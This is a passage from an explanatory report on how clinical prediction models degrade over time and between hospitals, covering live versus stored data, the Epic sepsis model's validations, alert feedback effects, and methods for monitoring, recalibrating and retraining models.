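Old records add patients but may reflect outdated care. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on the last four periods, on the full history, and on a random sample of the full history, equal in size to the four-period set. A period was a month in the COVID-19 data and a year in the other datasets. They used logistic regression, except for chest X-rays, where they used an image network. None of the comparisons involved time series.

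| Data | Full history compared with window | Same-size sample of full history |
|---|---|---|
| National COVID-19 records | Worse at every age of the model | About as good as the full history |
| COVID-19 records from one provider | Better | About as good as the window |
| MIMIC-IV, liver transplant list and chest X-rays | Similar or slightly worse at first, then better | About as good as the window |
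| Breast and lung cancer registries | Similar at first, better when the model is 8 to 22 years old | Better than the window at those ages |
| Colon cancer registry | Little difference | Little difference |

In MIMIC-IV, the transplant data and the X-rays, the full history seems to have helped mainly because it contained more patients. The advantage disappeared when a sample had the same spread of years but fewer patients.

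The national COVID-19 data had 941,140 patients and few inputs. A sample was enough for logistic regression to learn what it could, so adding patients from earlier periods brought no benefit, while the disease and its treatment were changing quickly.

Old data had a different advantage in the cancer registries. For lung cancer, models trained only on years when the registries used the EOD 10 scheme to record tumour spread (1988 to 2003) lost much of their accuracy when the registries dropped it. Models also trained on patients from before 1988 avoided this loss. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to make predictions without the scheme. Old records can therefore help when a change makes the data more like those of an earlier period, but not when the change is new.

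In intensive care, Nestor and colleagues' steadiest and generally most accurate models also used the full history, combined with grouped measurements. With grouped measurements, however, accuracy barely rose as the training data grew tenfold between the tests on 2003 and 2012. A few years of grouped data may therefore be nearly as good as ten for predicting death from a first day's readings.

The hypothetical hospital with records from 2015 to 2025 already plans to compare a four-year window with the full history. With little extra work, its analysts could also test a random sample of the full history that is the same size as the four-year window. If the full history won, they would know whether to look for more patients, perhaps from a partner hospital, or to keep records from a wide range of years.

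### Simple or complex models

Random splits can make complicated models look like a safer choice than they are. After grouping, Nestor and colleagues' four models were close together in random splits, with AUROCs for death between 0.83 and 0.86. On later years they spread out:

| Model, with grouped measurements | Random split | Later-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.81 |
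| LSTM | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GRU-D | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The two models that process the hours in order ranked last. This may be partly because the models for the earliest test years had little training data, which tends to hurt neural networks more than simpler models.

Zhou and colleagues found reversals that fit this pattern. In the cancer registries and the national COVID-19 data, logistic regression eventually overtook a neural network. Boosted trees also lost their lead for colon and lung cancer after about four years. The leads had been small. In a random split of the COVID-19 data, the AUROC was 0.852 for the network, 0.851 for boosted trees and 0.837 for logistic regression.

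Nestor and colleagues cite a similar result from Jung and Shah, who predicted wound healing. The most complex models clearly outperformed simpler ones only when the training and test data came from very similar conditions. A flexible model can learn combinations of inputs that logistic regression can't represent, and some of those combinations may reflect how one hospital worked in a particular year.

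But more complex models have done better where their complexity let them use much more information. BEHRT, the transformer for English general-practice records, kept a large lead over established risk scores for ten years, and it used whole medical histories while the scores used a short list of factors. Stanford's pretrained transformer was trained on many patients who were not in the simpler model's training data. A network that uses the same few dozen measurements as a logistic regression lacks this advantage. Logistic regression is quick to fit, so analysts can test it on the same later years as any network and see whether the network's lead lasts.

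## Does passing a later-year test show that a model will work in live use?

A good score on later years is encouraging, but a temporal split uses stored records and does not test two conditions of live use. First, a live model has to make each prediction from what the database holds at that moment, which is often less than it will hold a month later. Second, staff may act on the prediction, which can change the patient's outcome and what goes into the record.

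### What stored records conceal

The invented patient with pneumonia reached her prediction time at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. A test on stored records would use every entry dated before then, but some of those entries might not have existed yet:

| Entry | In the database at 2 p.m. on Tuesday | In the database a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at 1 p.m. | Nothing, because the nurse is busy | A reading typed in at 4 p.m. and dated 1 p.m. |
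| Lactate from noon | The number alone | The number and a flag marking it as high |
| Antibiotic order | A seven-day course | A three-day course, because a doctor changed the end date |
| Type of admission | Observation | Inpatient, after a correction |
| Ward on Monday night | Nothing, because a data feed failed | Intensive care |

Ötles and colleagues describe problems like these at the University of Michigan's hospital. Staff could take up to eight hours, the length of a nursing shift, to record non-urgent information. Flags for abnormal laboratory results could arrive a day after the results. Medication dates changed as doctors revised their plans, and the codes that showed which patients were inpatients also changed.

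Researchers rarely see the unfinished version of a patient's record. At Michigan, they worked from a research database that received its data between a day and a week late, and most later corrections arrived within 30 days of discharge. A test on a later year also uses records that have already been updated and corrected, so it can't reveal problems caused by unfinished records in live use.

One solution is to keep every version of a record, with the time each value became visible. Researchers could then test a model on the data it would have received in live use. Ötles and colleagues point out that Netflix built such a system for its own data, while hospital databases generally overwrite old values.

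### Splitting the gap between stored and live scores

Ötles and colleagues measured how much these differences matter for their model of *C. difficile* infection, a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. From July 2020 to June 2021 they ran it silently, meaning no clinician saw its daily predictions. The run covered 26,864 hospital stays, and the patient became infected in 188 of them (0.7%).

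The live model could not rely on the research database, so the researchers built a second data pipeline that delivered medicines, vital signs and locations within eight hours. After the year ended, they also extracted the same 26,864 stays from the research database. This gave them three sets of data:

- D_old: stored records from 2019–20
- D_stored: stored records from 2020–21
- D_live: the data that the model received during 2020–21

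If p(D) is the model's score on a dataset, with higher scores better, the performance gap is p(D_old) − p(D_live). Subtracting and adding p(D_stored) splits it in two:

p(D_old) − p(D_live) = [p(D_old) − p(D_stored)] + [p(D_stored) − p(D_live)]

The first bracket compares two years with the same pipeline, so it measures the effect of time. The second compares two pipelines in the same year. For the Brier score, where lower is better, the signs are reversed so that a positive number still means a loss of performance.

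| | Stored, 2019–20 | Stored, 2020–21 | Live, 2020–21 | Loss from time | Loss from pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

On stored records, the model's AUROC was slightly higher for the later patients than for the earlier ones, so a test on later years would have found no loss. Its AUROC was still lower in live use.

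The total AUROC gap of 0.011 has a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.056, so it could easily be due to chance. The pipeline's share of that gap was not statistically significant either. However, Ötles and colleagues resampled each dataset separately, even though the two from 2020–21 contain the same patients. Resampling the same patients in both would probably have given a narrower interval for the pipeline's effect.

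The time part also needs careful interpretation, because it compares one model's scores in two years without a newly trained model for comparison. Ötles and colleagues think the pandemic made infections easier to predict. Extra precautions may have prevented some hospital-acquired infections, leaving a larger share of cases that depended on how vulnerable the patient already was. The model could therefore have scored higher even if it was somewhat outdated.

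The Brier scores are high for such a rare event. Predicting the average risk of 0.7% for every patient would give a score of about 0.007, but the model scored 0.163 or worse. Since almost nobody became infected, the score is close to the average of the squared predictions, which implies that a typical patient's highest predicted risk was around 40%. The predicted risks are usable only for ranking patients, although Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair. The rise from 0.163 to 0.186 shows that predictions were generally higher in the later year.

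Because the alarm threshold was fixed, this lowered the share of flagged patients who became infected. The share was about one in 28 on the stored records of 2019–20 and one in 38 in the live run, even though infections had become slightly more common.

### What went wrong in the pipeline

The two pipelines usually agreed. Their risk scores for the same stays had a correlation of 0.9, and only 46 stays had scores that differed by more than 0.5. In 41 of these, the live pipeline had failed on many days of the stay. Overall, the live pipeline failed on 10 of the 356 days, after a problem with the feed that reports admissions and transfers.

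Small disagreements were much more common. About 77% of the inputs differed between the pipelines at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues took the live data from July to December 2020 and replaced one group of inputs at a time with the stored version. Before any replacement, the AUROC for those months was 0.769.

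| Inputs replaced with stored values | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines from earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medicines from the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The largest difference came from older information. The model used 90 days of medication history, but the research database was several days behind, so the live pipeline had to fill the gap from another source. The model also used inpatient codes, which can change, to decide which earlier stays to count. These months probably contained fewer than 100 infections, so the smaller changes in the table may be due to chance.

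Some of the faults are easy to fix. The two pipelines processed the same location data differently, and the hospital can use one set of code for both. Records that change are harder to deal with. Ötles and colleagues replaced medicine orders with records of the doses that nurses gave, which arrive later but change less.

This was one model at one hospital, and its developers had built the live pipeline themselves and checked it carefully. Performance could drop by more than 0.016 at a hospital that installs a model with less care.

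### Four systems in use for up to two years

The Michigan run lasted a year, and nobody acted on its scores. *Validation is not enough* follows four systems in ordinary use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during that time.

System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis 6 to 12 hours ahead. Both use vital signs, laboratory results and other entries recorded during a hospital stay. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D predicts bad outcomes within 30 days from features of CT and MRI scans, so neither is mainly a time-series model.

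The table gives results before launch, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
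| D: outcomes from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

Calibration had clearly worsened within six months for Systems A and B, while the AUROC was almost unchanged. By the later period, a tenfold difference in System A's predicted odds corresponded to only about a fivefold difference in the true odds. If the intercepts were calculated as usual, with the slope fixed at 1, the true odds were also about 30% lower than predicted on average. System A's event rate stayed near 9%, so this error must have come mostly from rising predictions.

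System D does not fit the paper's conclusion that calibration fails first. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still close to 1. A hospital that checked only calibration could have missed this early decline in how well the system ranked patients by risk.

The study also compared each month's calibration slope with possible causes. The coefficients below are standardised, and a more negative coefficient means a stronger link with a falling slope.

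| Possible cause | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Later arrival of data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Changes in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Changes in the event rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Changes in patients' demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing and late data were much more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the prediction was made, and nurses' notes. This is consistent with Michigan's experience that the data pipeline can harm performance more than a change in patients.

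However, these are only associations, and any two steady trends will correlate whatever the cause. The combined analysis of all four systems adjusted for time, which helps, but it can't show that fixing the missing data would have restored the slope. The published intervals also look narrow, at about ±0.14 for the largest coefficients, given that each system contributed at most 24 monthly points.

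A drop between the period before launch and early live use could also come from either the move to live data or the passage of time. Ötles and colleagues separated the two by extracting the live period again from settled records, but no one did that here. Staff also acted on the predictions, and if they prevented some of the events that Systems A and B predicted, both models would look overconfident. These possibilities are hard for outsiders to check because the systems and the organisation are anonymous.

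### The Epic sepsis model: a new hospital or a new year?

Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed it on data from three healthcare organisations, which did not include Michigan.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

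Guo and colleagues cite this result in their Stanford study as an example of temporal shift, because the training data came from 2013 to 2015. But the test also used a different hospital and a different definition of sepsis, so the low score is poor evidence of how quickly the model's performance declined over time. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise.

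Later tests help separate these explanations. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports another test at Michigan, on 77,582 stays from 2018 to 2020. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compares the original model with its successor on 227,091 live encounters at four US health systems. The table shows results for the original model only.

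| Place and period | Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Before sepsis began | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2018–2020 | All predictions until discharge | 0.87 |
| Michigan, 2018–2020 | Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Michigan, 2018–2020 | Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.65 to 0.84 |

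According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the original model has fixed coefficients, so all four health systems ran the same model. Their patients were also from similar years, yet the model's AUROC differed by 0.19 between them. At the health system where it did best, its AUROC was 0.84 even though its training data were about ten years old. That was far above its score at Michigan five years earlier. The difference between health systems was therefore much larger than any effect of the training data's age that these studies can show.

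An earlier study at nine hospitals also used a single period, from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes how its researchers used more than 800,000 encounters to investigate why accuracy varied.

The mix of cases is one likely reason. Version 2 of the model, which each hospital fine-tunes on its own past records, had an AUROC of 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 0.82 at Michigan. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it starts during a hospital stay, because those patients have more complicated illnesses.

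Kamran and colleagues' three scores come from the same model, hospital and patients, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.47 depends entirely on when the counted predictions were made. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The model used some of these orders as inputs, so it could give a patient a high risk score because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

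To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. It scored 0.60 before patients met the criteria and 0.51 before any sign of treatment, compared with 0.62 and 0.47 for Epic's model. The score of Epic's model fell more without data on what doctors had done, although neither model was useful that early.

An AUROC below 0.5 may exaggerate the failure, because the test used each patient's highest score. Patients who developed sepsis had often been in hospital for only a few hours before treatment began, while many others had several days in which to reach a high score. Even so, later-year tests that chose predictions in the way that gave 0.87 would have kept giving 0.87 without showing that doctors learned anything new from the model.

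Some cases also arise before a model can make a useful prediction. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients when calculating the AUROC, but a hospital that relies on the alerts would still have to find them.

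### The alert that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the Epic alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

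*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured the increase across four health systems, including Michigan, by comparing the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

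Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, but that alone can't explain the table. Even if none of the patients who left had triggered an alert, the share with an alert would have risen only to 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953. Many of the new patients must also have had high scores.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that the alerts were wrong. Severe COVID-19 can make people dangerously ill without a bacterial infection, so a high score may have correctly identified a patient in danger. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that found Epic's model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. If so, an AUROC would not have revealed the problem that the nurses noticed. Workflows built for bacterial sepsis also did not suit many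 of these patients.

No test on records from before 2020 could have predicted this particular failure.

### When a model changes the outcomes it is scored on

An alert is useful only if it changes what staff do, but treatment that prevents the predicted outcome can make the alert look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would develop sepsis. The table shows what the records contain in three situations, assuming the model outputs only a flag.

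| | Silent run | Alerts lead to effective treatment | Alerts lead only to more tests and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis, flagged patients | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Recorded sepsis, other patients | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 71% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

In the second column, early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 20 of the 40 flagged patients who would otherwise have developed it, and every score falls. If treatment had prevented 38 of the 40 cases, flagged patients would have had about the same rate of sepsis as everyone else, and the AUROC would have been about 0.5. A committee that looked only at these scores might switch off a model that was helping to prevent sepsis.

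The third column shows the opposite error. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, as Wong and colleagues apply them, a patient has sepsis if they have signs of failing organs and a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected when doctors order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. In this column, ten flagged patients have failing organs for another reason, and the alert prompts their doctors to test and treat them for infection. These patients now meet the criteria for sepsis, so the model seems more accurate even though its predictions and the patients' health are the same.

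Retraining can undo the benefit of the alerts. In the second situation, a new model would learn that patients with these readings have a 20% risk, because the data do not show what would have happened without the alerts. If staff act only on risks above 30%, the new model would no longer flag these patients. They would lose the early treatment, and sepsis would return to 60 cases. The next model, trained on those records, would learn the 40% risk again. To avoid this cycle, the hospital would need to account for which patients received treatment because of an alert.

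Some evidence suggests that alerts in live use affect outcomes. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to answer, so part of the difference may come from differences between the patients rather than from the faster response.

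A model can also alter its own inputs. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical case in which a patient gets a low score because staff have ordered few tests. The doctor is reassured by the low score and delays further tests, so the model still lacks the results that might have raised the score. Records from before the model's launch can't contain this effect.

In the 2026 test of Epic's two versions, the new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently. The alerts could have raised the new version's score by prompting more cultures and antibiotics, as in the third column, or lowered it by preventing sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was about as common as before at all four health systems, and note that the old version had already been sending alerts for years. Both facts are reassuring, but the alerts could still have prevented some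 cases and added a similar number, leaving the total stable.

A silent run uses live data but avoids these effects. Finlayson and colleagues suggest one when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting. A silent run can't show whether doctors will respond to the alerts or whether patients will benefit, and it becomes harder to arrange once staff depend on a system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the four health systems were already using the alerts to care for patients.

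## How are models in use monitored and updated?

A silent run tests a model for one period before launch. After launch, the patients and the records keep changing, so hospital staff have to notice when the model gets worse, find the cause and decide how to fix it. The most direct evidence of a decline depends on patient outcomes, which arrive late and in small numbers.

| What staff track | Needs outcomes? | When it becomes useful | What it can miss |
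|---|---|---|---|
| Missing and late inputs | No | The same day | A new treatment that changes patients' risk |
| Distribution of each input | No | After a few weeks of patients | The same |
| Share of patients with an alert | No | Within days | Whether the extra alerts are correct |
| Calibration | Yes | After dozens of events | A loss of ranking |
| AUROC | Yes | After hundreds of events | Risks that are all too high or too low |

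*Validation is not enough* describes an organisation that could see missing and late inputs when it made a prediction, but had to wait 3 to 14 days for sepsis outcomes and 2 to 8 weeks for outpatient diagnoses.

### Checking predicted deaths against real ones

Suppose a large hospital makes predictions for 1,000 intensive-care stays a month and 7% of the patients die. A basic calibration check has four steps:

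1. Save every prediction with its time and the version of the model.
2. Wait until the outcome window has closed and staff have recorded the outcome.
3. Add up the predicted risks of the latest 1,000 patients and compare the total with the number who died.
4. Act if the gap is larger than chance would produce and lasts for more than one check.

Suppose the predicted risks for one month's patients add up to 70. If the model is right, the number of deaths that month will usually fall between 55 and 85, so 60 deaths would not show whether the model is wrong. If every patient's odds of dying had halved, fewer than 40 would die, and staff would see the problem in the first month.

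*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for bedside monitoring, automates a similar check. Its software calculates the expected calibration error over a rolling window of recent predictions and compares it with the value from the original validation. If the error stays above a set tolerance, the software re-estimates only the final step of the model, which converts scores into risks. The tolerance has to allow for chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of one to two percentage points with 1,000 patients in ten equal groups.

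Software can also let the data determine the window's length. *A survey on detecting healthcare concept drift in AI/ML models* describes adaptive windowing, in which a program splits the recent predictions at every possible point and compares the average error before and after each split. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, the program reports a change and drops the oldest data. The method raises few false alarms, but it can miss large changes when the event is rare. With 1,000 patients on each side of a split, the basic formula at the 5% level requires a difference of about 0.11. A model that gave everyone a 7% risk would have a Brier score of only 0.065, so a useful model could become as uninformative as that one without triggering an alarm.

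### How large a fall in AUROC can one month reveal?

A change in ranking takes longer to detect. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC, A, from n₁ patients who died and n₀ who survived:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.80 with 70 deaths and 930 survivors, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The numerator is about 68 and the denominator is 65,100. The square root of their ratio gives a standard error of 0.032, so the 95% margin is ±0.06. A monthly AUROC of 0.75 is therefore compatible with no change from 0.80.

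The next table assumes that staff know the original AUROC of 0.80 exactly and raise an alarm when the new score falls below its 95% margin.

| Months pooled | Deaths | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true fall to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.032 | 35% |
| 3 | 210 | 0.019 | 75% |
| 6 | 420 | 0.013 | 96% |
| 12 | 840 | 0.009 | Over 99% |

These chances are optimistic because the original score has its own margin. Pooling also delays the alarm after a sudden fall because the window still contains months from before the fall. Checking each month separately causes false alarms. Even if nothing changes for two years, there is a 45% chance that at least one monthly score falls below the margin.

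Most hospitals are smaller than this. The hypothetical hospital with 4,000 eligible patients a year needs three months to reach 1,000 stays and 18 months to reach 420 deaths. It plans to use its model for only two years, so it could rely on AUROC to detect only a very large drop in performance.

### Comparing inputs without outcomes

Inputs are available immediately and for every patient, which makes them easier to track. The *dashi* software compares them between periods as follows:

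1. Divide the records into batches, such as months.
2. Estimate the distribution of an input in each batch. To look at many inputs together, first compress them into at most three dimensions.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between every pair of batches.
4. Draw each batch as a point, placed so that similar batches are close together, and join the points in order of time.

On the resulting plot, a sudden change appears as a gap, a gradual change as a steady path, and a seasonal change as a loop.

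For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, the distance is

√[½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)]

where D(P‖M) is the sum over all values of P × log₂(P/M). It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common. If the share of patients with a repeated lactate test rises from 20% to 40%, the distance is 0.19. When the MIMIC hospital changed its software, the old heart-rate item went from present to absent for nearly everyone, which gives a distance close to 1.

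Chance also produces some distance between months. If staff sort a laboratory value into 20 ranges and have 1,000 patients a month, two months with no real change will typically be about 0.08 apart. Staff can sensibly base the alarm level on the distances between months in which the model is known to have worked well.

Compression can also hide changes. When Fernández-Narro compressed the MIMIC-IV codes and demographic details to three dimensions, only 15% of the variation remained. The change to ICD-10 was still large enough to show up, and a different compression method served as a check. A fault in one laboratory feed might not appear in a plot of the compressed data, so staff should track the model's most important inputs separately.

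A change in a model's inputs doesn't always make its predictions worse. The changed input may have little weight in the model, or the model may already estimate risk correctly for the patients who have become more common. In the *dashi* study of 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region, the text of the call records changed noticeably in March 2020. Yet models that predicted whether a call was life-threatening scored higher on 2020 than on other years, regardless of which years they were trained on. The researchers think lockdown reduced the variety of emergencies and made the remaining calls easier to classify.

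Even when a model's performance falls, the size of the change in its inputs is a poor guide to the size of the fall. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to distinguish recent patients from those in the original training data. It did this almost perfectly for patients from 2022–2024, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Between 2019 and 2024, the original admission model's calibration became much worse, but its AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.80.

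Missing a real change in risk is more dangerous than a false alarm. If a new drug changes patients' risk but not their readings, comparing inputs will not reveal it. *dashi* can compare the inputs of patients who died with those of patients who survived, but that again requires outcome data. Input alarms are best used as a reason to investigate, backed up by checks of the model's predictions against outcomes.

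### Five repairs

Staff should check the data feed before they touch the model. If they recalibrate a model to compensate for missing laboratory results, its risks will be wrong again when someone repairs the feed. If the feed is sound, the options run from changing one number to switching the model off:

| Repair | What changes | What it can mend | Rough amount of new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the intercept | One number | Risks that are too high or too low overall | 50 to 100 events |
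| Adjust the intercept and slope | Two numbers | Also risks that are too extreme or too cautious | 100 to 200 events |
| Refit | Every weight, with the same inputs | Inputs that have become more or less informative | Tens of events per weight for a regression, with no simple rule for networks |
| Rebuild | The inputs, the outcome or the type of model | New record software or a new definition of the outcome | About as much as the original model, plus a new validation |
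| Withdraw | Nobody uses the model | Harm that staff cannot quickly correct | None |

For the model whose predicted odds are all twice the true odds, subtracting 0.69 from every patient's log-odds turns a predicted 40% into the correct 25%. One month of data from the large hospital, with 70 deaths, would be enough to estimate that intercept to within about ±0.26 and the slope to within about ±0.25. That is precise enough to correct a halving of the odds but not a 10% change.

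Neither adjustment changes how patients rank by predicted risk, so neither can improve AUROC. Debray and colleagues note that both also work badly when the effects of individual inputs have changed and the calibration errors vary across the range of risks. For example, when Medicare stopped paying for inpatient consultations, heart failure no longer helped predict whether a patient would have one. Lowering everyone's predicted risk would have left it too high for patients with heart failure and too low for others.

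Withdrawal needs no statistics at all. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained, long before anyone could have calculated a reliable AUROC.

### Choosing how much to change

Analysts can let a statistical test choose the repair. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends one such test, called a closed testing procedure, to models with several possible outcomes. For an ordinary yes-or-no outcome it works like this:

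1. Refit the model on the new data. If it does not fit significantly better than the original, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the original plus a new intercept. If refitting is not significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept and slope. If refitting is not significantly better, change only those two numbers.
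4. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

The method is meant to make a large change to a model only when there is enough evidence for it, as *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* explains when applying it to heart-valve patients.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared this procedure with simpler policies. They used a US registry of lung transplants, not time series, and a logistic regression that predicts death within a year. They built the model on patients from 2007–2009, when 17.8% died, and simulated quarterly updates from 2010 to 2015, when 13.2% died. They tested each version on the next quarter's patients. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

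| Policy | Newest quarter only: Brier | AUROC | Slope | Last eight quarters: Brier | AUROC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

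Updating the model by changing one number worked as well as any other method. Refitting on the newest quarter meant estimating 15 numbers from 60 deaths, and the resulting risks were far too extreme. Refitting on eight quarters, or about 480 deaths, worked as well as changing one number but never better.

Closed testing, which is meant to prevent bad refits, selected a refit five times when applied to single quarters of data. Such tests are unreliable with four deaths per estimated parameter, and each later update started from a model that refitting had already made worse. A hospital that wants to automate the choice should set a minimum number of events for refitting.

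This model was weak, so the results may understate what refitting can do for a better one. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115, which is better than the model that was never updated and nearly as good as the best policies. Schnellinger and colleagues also simulated updating the model with patients' one-year outcomes in time for the next quarter's patients, although those outcomes take a year to become known. Real updates would have lagged by at least a year, so the simulation makes frequent updating look better than it could be in practice.

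Updating less often barely changed the intercept policy's Brier score, which was 0.114 with updates every two years and 0.113 with quarterly updates. Refitting worked better at longer intervals because each refit used data on more new deaths.

Updating a model on a sliding window of recent patients requires balancing recency against sample size. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, used a window of the latest 2,000 patients. The window size was based partly on sample-size formulas. The study then compared five ways of updating the model on that window, ranging from fitting a new intercept to full retraining.

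### How often to retrain

The Perth Children's Hospital study by Williams and colleagues had far more data, with 409,307 emergency visits between July 2018 and June 2024. Their model combined boosted trees, neural networks and regression to predict whether a child would be admitted. It used triage details and nurses' notes rather than a series of measurements. The researchers tested ten retraining schedules, from weekly to never, by replaying five years of past records.

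Besides AUROC, they measured how far the predicted number of admissions was from the real number, which averaged about 38 a day.

| Retraining | AUROC | Average error in daily admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Calibration worsened long before ranking did. By 2024, the model that was never retrained was off by 10.6 admissions a day, mostly because it predicted too few. That error would have made it useless to a bed manager, although its AUROC was still 0.80.

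The published errors look too small for a daily measure. With 187 visits a day and a Brier score of 0.113, chance alone should make even a perfectly calibrated model miss by almost four admissions on a typical day. The figures may be errors in weekly averages, where overestimates on some days cancel out underestimates on others. Using weekly averages would not change the ranking of the schedules.

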